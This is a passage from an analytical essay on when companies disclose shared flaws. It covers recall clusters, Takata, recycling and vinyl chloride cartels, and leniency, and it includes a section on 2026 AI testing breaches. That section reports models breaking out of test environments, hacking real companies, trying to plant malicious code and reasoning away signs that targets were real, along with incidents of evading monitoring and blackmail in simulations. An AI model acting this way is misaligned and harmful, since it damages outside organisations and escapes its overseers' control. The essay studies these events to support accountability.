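Chance alone would produce many apparent clusters. The 3,117 recalls over 48 years average one every 5.6 days, or about six in 34 days, not many fewer than the 7.6 that followed the first recall in a typical cluster. Mukherjee and colleagues accounted for differences between companies and between quarters, and for the age and sales of each car model, and still found that recalls provoked others. But on each of the 15 days after a recall, another was only 2% to 8% more likely than usual. The 73% therefore can't be the share of recalls that carmakers deliberately timed.

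The recalls in many clusters concerned unrelated defects, which counts against common suppliers as the explanation. Larry Dominique, a former Nissan engineer, says in MPR News' *Massive recalls give the auto industry an unwanted record* (2014) that carmakers' reliance on single suppliers multiplies the effect of a defect. If that explained the clusters, the recalls in each should mostly concern the same part, but in 185 of the 266 clusters, no later recall involved the same component, such as brakes or steering, as the first. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) gives a later example. In August 2017 Ford announced a recall over leaky fuel tank valves, and within days Honda announced one over a fuel tank and Chrysler one over an oil hose.

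Pressure from the regulator is harder to rule out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees car safety in the US, might press several companies about different defects in the same month, and adjusting for each quarter would not remove that effect. But pressure alone would not explain why the first recall brings the largest penalty. First recalls also tended to be larger than later ones, so size could explain some of the difference in penalties if the adjustments for it were imperfect.

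The biggest gap in the evidence is the date when a carmaker learned of a defect, which NHTSA doesn't require it to report. Without that date, nobody can measure how long a company waited. Makers of medicines and medical devices must report it to the Food and Drug Administration, and Roddel reports that the researchers want the same rule for cars. The rule would not lower the penalty for disclosing first, but it would make waiting riskier, because anyone could later see that a company had known about a defect for a year and announced it two days after a rival's recall.

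### The Takata airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbag inflators to most of the large carmakers. Many of them used an ammonium nitrate propellant, which degrades over years of humidity and temperature changes. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the degraded propellant can burn too fast and burst the inflator, throwing pieces of metal at the people in the car. The US recalls grew to 67 million airbags in more than 42 million vehicles, according to Consumer Reports. *Takata airbag death added to global tally six years after it happened* (Davies, 2024) reports 28 deaths in the US and at least 40 worldwide.

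Takata knew the most about its faulty inflators. It admitted giving carmakers false test data from 2000 to 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties* (2017), and its executives kept withholding the real results after inflators began injuring and killing people. The Fiscal Times' *Timeline* (2014) cites a Reuters report that Takata investigated a rupture in a BMW as early as 2003.

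Honda was the first carmaker to act. When an inflator burst in one of its cars in Alabama in 2004, Honda and Takata both told NHTSA that it was an anomaly (Borris, 2015, *NHTSA's Historical Timeline of Events Regarding Takata Inflator Ruptures*). After four more ruptures, Honda recalled 3,940 cars in November 2008. It recalled only these because it believed Takata's explanation that workers at one plant had mishandled the propellant during a six-week period. As more inflators burst and Takata changed its explanation, Honda kept expanding the recall, which covered more than a million cars by the end of 2011.

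Other carmakers could have taken this as a warning. *Who Are the Victims of Takata's Fraud?*, an article by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, argues that they learned of two more ruptures from the notice Honda filed in 2008. But the U.S. House of Representatives' detailed timeline, *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2015), lists no recall by any of them until April 2013.

By Dye and Sridharan's reasoning, Honda's recall should have started a herd of recalls by other carmakers. A likely reason it didn't is that Takata had blamed a brief mistake at one plant that spoiled a few thousand of Honda's inflators, which gave buyers and regulators little reason to suspect Toyota's or Ford's. R stayed low for the other carmakers because outsiders didn't know their cars had the same defect.

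That changed on 11 April 2013, when Takata notified NHTSA of a possible defect in passenger-side inflators. The timeline lists recalls by Honda, Toyota, Nissan and Mazda under the same date, and BMW followed in May. Together they recalled about 1.9 million cars in the US. In June 2014 NHTSA asked carmakers to help collect inflators from hot, humid places such as Florida and Puerto Rico, and seven carmakers launched campaigns on 19 and 20 June. By October 2015, 12 carmakers had begun recalls.

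The immediate causes of these recalls were a supplier's report and a regulator's request, although the recalls look like hiding in the herd. When companies truly share a defect, a third party that deals with all of them can prompt them to disclose at once, so that none has to go first. That third party can also delay disclosure. Takata refused in December 2014 to declare a nationwide defect in its driver-side inflators and declared one only in May 2015. In the meantime, Borris writes, the carmakers expanded their recalls of those inflators nationwide themselves.

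Some carmakers may have known more than their recalls suggested. *Lawsuit alleges automakers knew of deadly Takata airbag defects* (Overly, 2017) describes a court filing alleging that Honda, Ford, BMW, Toyota and Nissan had known of problems with Takata's airbag inflators for over a decade, but kept buying them because Takata was cheap and could supply enough. GoAuto reports further allegations, including that an inflator burst during testing at a Toyota facility in 2003 and that Ford overrode its own inflator expert. Carrier Management (2017) reported that Nissan and BMW made their own claims against Takata.

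If the allegations are true, the carmakers' behaviour was closer to keeping quiet independently than to colluding. Each would have had its own reason to do so, because of the price and supply of inflators. None of these accounts describes an agreement among them to conceal the defect, although carmakers have formed cartels over other matters.

The penalties came late. According to the U.S. House of Representatives timeline, Honda admitted in November 2014 that it had not told NHTSA about 1,729 claims of deaths and injuries, some involving Takata airbags. NHTSA fined Honda $70 million the following January. Gardner Business Media's *U.S. Confirms $1 Billion Takata Airbag Settlement* reports that Takata also paid a $70 million fine in 2015, for failing to report the defect promptly. By then Takata had been falsifying its reports for about 15 years and had sold more than $1 billion worth of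 the inflators.

Takata's $1 billion criminal penalty in 2017 consisted of a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers, which the Justice Department regarded as victims of the fraud. Prosecutors also charged three Takata executives, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*. Seven carmakers agreed to civil settlements worth over $1.5 billion, according to *Ford Motor to Settle Takata Airbag Case for 300 Million* (2018), a summary by the law firm Lieff Cabraser. The settlements show that relying on a dishonest supplier was expensive, though they don't prove that any carmaker knew of the defect.

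For Takata, H was large enough to help destroy the company. That prospect evidently did not make its managers come forward while q must have seemed low. Coming forward did not get easier later, because each year of false reports added to what they would have had to admit.

### When buyers blame companies without the fault

The carmakers in the Takata case had all bought defective inflators, but a scandal can also hurt rivals that had no part in it. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had equipped diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, measured how much the scandal hurt the other German carmakers. They compared how these companies and others fared before and after the scandal, and estimated from buyers' choices how much buyers valued the cars. Buyers valued the other German carmakers'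 vehicles $2,057 less on average after the scandal, and those companies' annual sales were 34.6% lower as a result.

This effect is much larger than the brief dip in share prices around a typical recall. The Volkswagen case also differs because the company had deceived regulators and did not choose when the deception was disclosed. A developer that honestly reports a flaw it has just found might do its rivals far less harm.

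In Dye and Sridharan's argument, a disclosure hurts silent rivals because outsiders infer that they have similar news. The car buyers in this study seem to have made a cruder inference from a shared nationality. If AI customers did the same, a developer could face a high R when a rival disclosed a flaw, even if its own model did not have that flaw. The developer would then have good reason to publish evidence that its model was sound, if customers could check the evidence. If they could not, it would be better off if the rival kept quiet.

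### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A developer could also warn only its rivals about a danger, but they may ignore the warning, and even a visible accident might not change their behaviour. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to develop artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) in which the loser gets almost nothing. After a limited disaster, the competitors believe the technology is more dangerous, but they keep racing because the loser still gets almost nothing. In the model, an accident changes their behaviour only if it also changes the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

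*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, published in 2026, describes two competing developers, each with its own system for detecting signs of danger. Each developer's evidence starts out private, and each decides whether to share it with the other and whether to start a costly safety project. In one result, both developers set too high a threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the physics term for a system that lags behind the forces acting on it.

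A developer that wants its rival to slow down has a motive to exaggerate a danger. If it shares only its most alarming evidence, the rival may doubt everything it shares. The paper also concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

Suppose a developer, Birch, thinks there is a 20% chance that a flaw is dangerous, and is sure that its competitor, Alder, would warn it if so. Birch also thinks that if the flaw were harmless, Alder would send a false warning half the time to slow it down. The probability of a true warning is then 0.2, and the probability of a false one is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. When a warning arrives, the chance that the flaw is dangerous is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or about 33%. If Birch could check most of the evidence, so that Alder would risk a false warning about a harmless flaw only 5% of the time, the same warning would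 raise Birch's estimate to about 83%.

Shared failure modes should be among the easier dangers to warn a rival about. Alder can give Birch the test that exposed the flaw, and Birch can run it on its own assistant rather than trust Alder's results. A warning about behaviour seen only in Alder's most advanced, unreleased model is much harder to check, because Birch may have nothing comparable to test and Alder may be unwilling to let a competitor examine the model.

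## The 2026 testing breaches at four AI developers

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn how well it can hack. In a common kind, called "capture the flag", the model must find a hidden piece of information by breaking into simulated computers. For these tests, developers often switch off safeguards that the public version of the model would have.

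The breaches had two separate causes. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other incidents, the models did not need to break out, because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly offline test environment connected to the internet. The testing firm Irregular ran exercises for all four developers in that environment, so the fault was a shared failure mode. Company statements and press reports show roughly when each developer learned of it and told the public.

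### How one disclosure led to another

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the activity, and that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. The announcement doesn't say when OpenAI noticed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have disclosed the breach if Hugging Face had not.

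The news prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next. The review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, but had still not managed to reach the third.

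The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review. If so, nobody concealed the fault during those three months. Unlike Alder and Birch, real developers must first decide whether to look for a flaw, and a developer that expects to find something embarrassing has a reason not to look.

OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic something specific to look for. This is one kind of spillover, the gain or loss that one company's disclosure causes its rivals. Anthropic also benefited from the details OpenAI published. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic thanks OpenAI for sharing them and describes testing its own models in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face breach.

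### One fault, four announcements

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that the same test environment had let OpenAI's models onto the internet, where they broke into a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, along with another incident that was about to become public anyway.

That incident happened in an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in the exercise had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no model had escaped, because the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human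 reviewer stopped it.

The institute told OpenAI about this on 3 August and published its report the next day, naming both developers. OpenAI attributed the other 17 actions only to "another lab". It also disclosed the Irregular incident, which it could have left out, and added that Irregular had mentioned related incidents at other developers.

On 5 August, Meta became the next developer to confirm that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Mann had broken the story in The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Huo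 (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts. The admission came at an awkward time for Meta, which had just launched a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

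In May, Gemini broke into three companies' systems. Google said nothing about this in public until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, as saying that her team had contacted those affected and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google also said that the break-ins did no damage and that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google said it hadn't disclosed the incidents publicly because it didn't think they required it, according to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

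| Developer | Learned of its Irregular incidents | Told the public | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | Anthropic's announcement, and notice of the UK institute's findings |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | The Information's report |
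| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal's report |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the break-ins in May, but Anthropic dates its earliest to April. Anthropic worked from its own transcripts, so its date is probably right for its own models. The connection may have stayed open for weeks, with different models finding it at different times.

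Irregular has confirmed that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue. Constantin argues that the breaches are therefore about managing a supplier rather than about four companies losing control of their models. This is a fair account of the open connection, but it leaves out what the models did once they were online. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By 31 August it was also blaming two faults in the models, which had reasoned away signs that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

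The UK institute's incident also suggests a problem in the models, since agents from two developers overstepped there without any accidental connection. The problem varied between models, as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

R, the loss from staying silent when a rival discloses, depends on whether the fault was only in Irregular's test environment or partly in the models. Any developer's models could have the same fault, but if the fault was only in the test environment, the public has no reason to suspect a developer that never used Irregular. Takata's story about one careless factory kept suspicion off other carmakers in the same way.

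### Who came forward, and why

Of the four developers, only Anthropic disclosed its Irregular incidents when no outside report about its own models had been published or, as far as anyone has said, was being prepared. OpenAI already had to respond to the UK institute's findings. Meta and Google confirmed what journalists had found.

Anthropic was the first to disclose the Irregular fault, but OpenAI had admitted nine days earlier that its own models had hacked someone, in a more serious breach. This probably lowered F, the loss from disclosing alone. Anthropic used the contrast in its account, pointing out that it had found the incidents itself, that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped. Carmakers that announce a recall after a rival does get a similar benefit.

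The chance of exposure had also risen since April, when nobody knew what had happened. Once Anthropic had told Irregular and the affected organisations, any of them could have made it public, and Irregular had other clients to warn.

Google's silence is harder to reconcile with the model. After 5 August three rivals had disclosed, so Google could either disclose too and take J, the loss if everyone discloses, or stay silent and take R. The model treats R as fixed, but for Google it was partly uncertain. Outsiders didn't know whether Google had the same problem, so silence would do it little harm unless the story came out.

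Suppose joining the others in disclosing in August would have harmed Google by 15 units, while silence harmed it by 2 through suspicion, plus 40 if someone exposed it later. Silence was then less harmful if 2 + 40s < 15, where s is the chance of exposure, which means s below about 33%. At least five organisations knew about the break-ins: Google, Irregular and the three companies. If each independently had a 10% chance of letting the secret out, s was 41%. On these figures Google should have disclosed, but silence would have been the better choice if it thought each organisation was only half as likely to talk.

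In the short run, silence spared Google some trouble. On 7 August Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, sent Meta a long list of questions about its incident. She asked whether any Meta model had gained unauthorised access before and, if so, why the company hadn't disclosed it. Her letter also discusses OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google. Questions like hers make disclosure riskier for a developer that has other incidents to hide. When Google's incident became public, the company got worse headlines for being late. TechSpot's headline was that Google had "kept it quiet for months", though about seven weeks had passed since Irregular's warning. Bad headlines don't establish that a developer lost customers, and none of these accounts measures what any of the four developers lost.

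People appear to have blamed the whole industry. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones from any company, and that security now mattered more when businesses chose technology suppliers. Blunt Rochester called for federal testing standards and disclosure rules, which would apply to every developer. The first developer to disclose a failure faces a smaller penalty when the whole industry shares the blame.

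### Was there an agreement to stay silent?

There is no public evidence that the four developers agreed to conceal the Irregular fault, and nobody quoted in these accounts alleges that they did. Several of the developers' actions would have been odd if they had. Anthropic named Irregular and encouraged other developers to search their own records, and OpenAI told the public that other developers had related incidents. Any such agreement would have failed within days of Irregular's warnings.

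The developers had the means to reach an understanding, since they shared a supplier and OpenAI, at least, had learned from it that rivals were affected. OpenAI's account of the UK institute's test did not name Anthropic. OpenAI may have been following an unspoken custom of not embarrassing a competitor, or it may have thought that naming Anthropic was the institute's job, which the institute did the same day. Internal messages could settle the matter, but they are not public.

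Delay has innocent explanations too. A developer needs time to check what its models did, because early accounts can be wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI each published six days after learning of their Irregular incidents, which seems a short time for such checks. Affected organisations should hear before the public does, and some may ask for privacy. A developer may also reasonably wait until the supplier has repaired the fault, as under a disclosure embargo.

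These reasons explain a delay of a week or two better than a delay of seven weeks. Irregular told Reuters on 5 August that there were no open issues left, so Google could hardly have been waiting for a repair after that. Google's stated view that public disclosure wasn't necessary is enough to explain the delay. It had told the companies concerned, it believed they had suffered no damage, and the public already knew about the faulty test environment. A fourth announcement would have added little about the fault, but customers and governments would have learned that Google's models were among those affected, and Google had an obvious interest in their not knowing. This was still a decision by one company, made after its rivals had already made their announcements.

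Irregular dealt with all four developers, so it was in the best position to make them all disclose at once. It warned them within days, which was far better than Takata's conduct, but the public learned only from the press that Google was affected. The developers were Irregular's customers, and a testing firm that announces its customers' failures may lose their business. The UK institute had no such customers to lose, and it published a week after discovering its incident, even though the report was embarrassing for it. Whether private testers have a right to publish depends on their contracts.

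### What remained unpublished

A week after Google's admission, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her anonymous sources said the incidents had happened both in internal tests and in the real world, and that many were not yet public. The incidents included attempts to get round safeguards, escape test environments or avoid monitoring.

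The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some incidents came from tests in which the developers deliberately tried to make models misbehave, and most had caused no known harm. Large numbers of tests also produce large numbers of incidents. Mills cites a test in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its environment in 1.5% of runs, though the tasks could not be completed any other way. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce more than 10,000 incidents. If break-ins like those at Irregular occurred at the rate Anthropic found, it would take about 235 million runs to produce 10,000 of them. Most of the incidents under investigation must therefore have been much milder, or have come from tests designed to provoke them.

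An incident that no one has published separately is not necessarily concealed. Anthropic published the 1.5% figure in the model's system card, which developers release with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. For misbehaviour that testers provoke on purpose, a rate is probably more useful than thousands of individual reports. A rate is not enough when a model has harmed someone outside the company, because that person needs to know about it.

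Mills reports that in the preceding days OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and the company paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

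So two competitors had many similar incidents that they had not published. This is consistent with parallel silence, but also with two unfinished investigations. One way to distinguish them is to look at what the companies publish when they finish investigating. A developer investigating in good faith should eventually report the serious cases, including those that no journalist or victim has found. Mills doesn't describe any agreement between the companies to withhold incidents.

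### When developers publish their rivals' failures

Developers have sometimes published failures that they share with competitors, even when nobody else was about to reveal those failures. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In its best-known scenario, a model that handles a fictional company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

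A month earlier, Anthropic had reported blackmail only by Claude Opus 4. By testing its competitors' models as well, it showed that the whole industry shared the failure, and it didn't need anyone's consent to do so. In the model's terms, Anthropic's loss moved from F towards J. Anthropic also released the test code so competitors could check the results. Its own model's high blackmail rate made it harder to dismiss the study as an attack on competitors.

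OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer and agreed to test each other's public models. They published the results in parallel in August 2025. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, and that every model it studied from either company at least sometimes tried blackmail. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. This agreement between rivals supported disclosure rather than concealment, because each company knew that the other would publish too and neither had to go first.

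Developers risked much less by disclosing these failures than by disclosing the break-ins of 2026. The failures occurred in simulations, so there were no victims who might sue. The models were also on public sale, so anyone could discover the same behaviour, and the developers would have gained little by concealing it. The evidence of Gemini's break-ins, by contrast, was in records of tests that Irregular had run for Google, and no rival could have found it by buying access to Gemini.

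## Pacts of silence, and how immunity for the first to confess breaks them

Nobody has shown that the four AI developers agreed to keep quiet about their testing breaches, but companies in other industries have made such agreements and kept them for years. Internal papers from investigations and lawsuits show how. Competition authorities now try to break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses.

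### The carmakers' agreement on recycling

On 1 April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association, ACEA, about €458 million for colluding over the recycling of old cars. According to Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel*, 16 carmakers took part for more than 15 years, but Mercedes-Benz paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. *Car industry settles competition law case*, published the same day by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, announced fines of £77.7 million for similar conduct in Britain.

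Many of the carmakers had agreed not to pay the businesses that dismantled their customers' old cars and not to advertise how recyclable their new cars were. The law required a car to be at least 85% recyclable and 95% recoverable, a broader measure that also counts material burned for energy. Some models did much better. One Opel employee thought the Hummer H3 was at least 97% recyclable.

The full decision by the UK's CMA, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), follows the advertising agreement through 15 years of minutes and emails. At an ACEA meeting in May 2002, a participant reminded the others that recycling was "no competitive issue" and that they must not use their figures to promote sales. The reason, according to the minutes of a 2005 meeting, was that regulators might impose stricter targets on all manufacturers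 if one showed off excellent figures. A note of another meeting contains advice for companies with high figures to recalculate them until they were close to the legal minimum.

The carmakers faced a prisoner's dilemma like that of Alder and Birch, who need a pact to stay silent. A carmaker could gain by advertising a better recyclability figure, but all of them feared what would happen if everyone did. In 2007, a Mitsubishi importer competing for a sale asked how recyclable a pickup truck was. A Mitsubishi employee replied that giving out the highest possible figure would make the industry's "gentleman's agreement" meaningless.

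In June 2007, at a meeting at Mercedes-Benz's headquarters in Stuttgart, the companies wrote the agreement down as the ELV Charta, after "end-of-life vehicle". They promised to avoid a "competitive race" and extended the agreement to cover the amount of recycled material in their cars. Renault insisted on advertising its recycled material, and the others let it. In 2010 an ACEA working group decided not to approve the Charta formally because it might cause antitrust problems, but the companies kept following it.

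The carmakers also watched one another's advertising. In January 2011 a Ford employee complained to Nissan about a press release that called its electric Leaf 99% recyclable, and Nissan promised not to use such figures for the time being. When the claim appeared on Nissan's website that August, a Jaguar Land Rover employee reported it to ACEA and later called it "clearly a flagrant breach" of the industry's position. Nissan eventually replaced the figure in Europe with a more general claim.

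Several employees told the CMA that higher figures would have misled buyers, because almost anything can be recycled at a high enough cost. This objection had some merit for the Leaf, since Nissan had used a Japanese definition that counted burning for energy as recycling. But most complaints at the time were about Nissan breaking the agreement, not about the accuracy of its figure.

The carmakers hid a good quality of their cars rather than a hazard. The cars were more recyclable than the brochures stated, and concealing this injured nobody. But buyers who cared about recycling lost a way to compare cars, and the companies had less reason to improve them.

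### Vinyl chloride

The makers of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make the plastic PVC, hid a hazard that killed people. In 1954 the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the American industry's trade body, set a limit of 500 parts per million for the gas in the air that workers breathed. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) quotes a 1959 letter in which a toxicologist at Dow Chemical told his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that this level would cause "rather appreciable injury" to full-time workers, and asked him to keep the opinion in confidence.

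In Italy, the cancer researcher Cesare Maltoni found tumours in animals that had breathed vinyl chloride at 250 ppm, half the limit for workers. European chemical companies had helped to pay for his experiments. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, describes how American companies signed a secrecy agreement with the European sponsors in 1972 and heard the results that November at the trade association's headquarters in Washington. The representative of the British company ICI refused to discuss the research until everyone had cleared the tables of notepaper.

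In January 1973 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ordered anyone with information about the hazards of vinyl chloride to submit it. This legally required the companies to disclose what they had promised one another to keep secret. PBS's *The Program*, a collection of the companies' papers, shows that in May the association's position was that it should not volunteer information about the European project but could not deny knowing of it if asked. The papers also show that a Union Carbide official warned that month that one of the association's letters could be read as evidence of "an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the companies didn't at least inform the government.

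In July industry representatives met NIOSH. They mentioned an earlier Italian study that had found cancers at 30,000 ppm, but apparently not Maltoni's finding at 250 ppm. Two days later Union Carbide noted with satisfaction in a memo that the chances of hasty action by NIOSH were "materially lessened". A Dow toxicologist who attended the meeting later said that NIOSH had been told about the tumours at 250 ppm, but the agency's notes and its staff's recollections did not support his account.

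The industry argued in its defence that companies commonly made such agreements about preliminary research. Maltoni also presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, though regulators don't seem to have noticed. Wanting to wait for a study to finish, though reasonable, doesn't justify withholding its results from a regulator that has asked for everything.

The papers also show the companies estimating what exposure would cost them, the quantity H in Alder and Birch's case. According to a Union Carbide memo of February 1973, workers' compensation laws limited what a company would owe its employees, but a company that sold vinyl chloride as a propellant for aerosol sprays faced "essentially unlimited liability" to the whole US population. Several companies therefore considered leaving the aerosol market, which was small. But minutes from January 1973 record a worry that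 discouraging aerosol use too insistently would draw attention to the danger in factories. By July, Dow had stopped selling vinyl chloride for aerosols, while the workplace limit remained at 500 ppm.

The silence ended in January 1974, when Goodrich told the government and then the public that it was investigating the deaths of three workers at its plant in Kentucky. They had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, the cancer that Maltoni had found in his animals. This cancer killed only about two dozen people a year in the United States, and a company doctor, John Creech, had spotted the cluster. The deaths were probably going to be discovered anyway, so Goodrich had little to gain by waiting.

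Regulators cut the limit to 1 ppm. The industry had predicted costs of up to $90 billion, but a later analysis put them at $278 million, according to Soffritti and colleagues. The prediction was partly a lobbying tactic, but if executives believed even a small part of it, they greatly overestimated what disclosure would cost them.

### Diesel exhaust and tobacco

In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, now Mercedes-Benz Group, not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Diesel exhaust is a hazard, but the agreement limited product quality and did not hide evidence of danger. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported this cartel too.

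In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. They hid those dangers by publicly denying them, not just by keeping quiet. The government brought the case under a racketeering law, not antitrust law.

### What held the pacts together

Trade associations gave both the carmakers and the chemical companies a reason to meet. ACEA also helped enforce the carmakers' agreement, as its staff and committees took up complaints about advertisements that broke it. Companies in each industry expected to suffer together if the truth came out, the carmakers from stricter recycling targets and the chemical companies from a scare about PVC in food packaging.

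The carmakers could easily tell when someone broke the agreement because advertisements are public, but they had little power to punish a breach. A Jaguar Land Rover employee had warned colleagues that a breach would bring "company censure" from ACEA. He told the CMA that this meant an intense discussion. That threat was probably enough because few buyers chose a car for its recyclability, so a company gained little by cheating. A pact to hide a flaw that could decide which AI model a customer buys would need a stronger threat.

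Sixteen carmakers kept their pact for 15 years, although pacts should be easier to keep with fewer members. The number of people who know a secret may matter more than the number of companies. In the vinyl chloride case, a trade association memo listed the members of a task group and restricted information about the European research to them. The carmakers didn't need to be so careful, because their secret was dull and harmed nobody.

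### The race to confess

In *Leniency Programs*, Polo and Motta (2005) define leniency as rules that reduce penalties for cartel members that leave the cartel and help the authorities investigate it. The United States introduced the first programme in 1978 and reformed it in 1993. Many other countries have since adopted similar rules, usually with full immunity only for the first company to confess.

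Suppose Alder and Birch have a pact of silence worth 10 to each. A competition authority has a 10% chance of uncovering it on its own and would then fine each company 40. The expected fine is therefore 4, so the pact leaves each company 6 better off. Without leniency, neither will report the pact, because the company that reported it would be fined too.

Now suppose the first to confess goes free and the other loses the full 40. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses 20 on average.

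| | Birch stays silent | Birch confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alder stays silent | Each gains 6 on average | Alder loses 40, Birch loses nothing |
| Alder confesses | Alder loses nothing, Birch loses 40 | Each loses 20 on average |

Mutual silence is still an equilibrium, but now so is mutual confession. As in a stag hunt, Alder's best choice depends on how far it trusts Birch to stay silent. Let p be the chance that Birch confesses. Alder gets 6(1 − p) − 40p on average by staying silent and −20p by confessing, so it should confess when p is above about 23%. Birch knows this, so it has to consider whether Alder might confess out of fear that Birch will.

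A larger fine makes it riskier to trust a partner to stay silent. With a fine of 80, Alder should confess if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that Birch will. Even if the authority has no chance of discovering the pact by itself, doubling the fine from 40 to 80 lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%. The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo and his colleagues found the same effect in a laboratory experiment. When the first to report got immunity, high fines deterred people from forming cartels even with no risk of outside detection, apparently because they feared that their partners would report them.

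An investigation can start a race to confess. If the chance that the authority will prove its case rises above 25%, the expected fine exceeds the pact's value of 10, and Alder should confess, whatever it expects Birch to do. The confession can also be confidential at first, so Alder already has immunity by the time Birch finds out and can retaliate.

Massimo Motta and Michele Polo warned in their 2003 model that leniency can also encourage cartels, because companies that expect reduced fines have less to fear from forming one. If Alder and Birch could each halve their fines by cooperating after they were caught, the average fine would fall from 4 to 2. Motta and Polo still found leniency worthwhile for an authority that lacks the resources to prevent collusion, because it breaks up more cartels and shortens investigations. Reserving full immunity for the first company to confess limits the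 harm, since no company that joins a cartel can count on being first.

Mercedes-Benz avoided €35 million in EU fines by confessing in the recycling case, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*. In the UK, it approached the CMA before the investigation opened in March 2022 and received full immunity. Other carmakers came forward only afterwards and got smaller reductions for cooperating: 45% for Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Citroën and Vauxhall, and 25% for Mitsubishi, before a further discount for settling.

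### Does leniency work?

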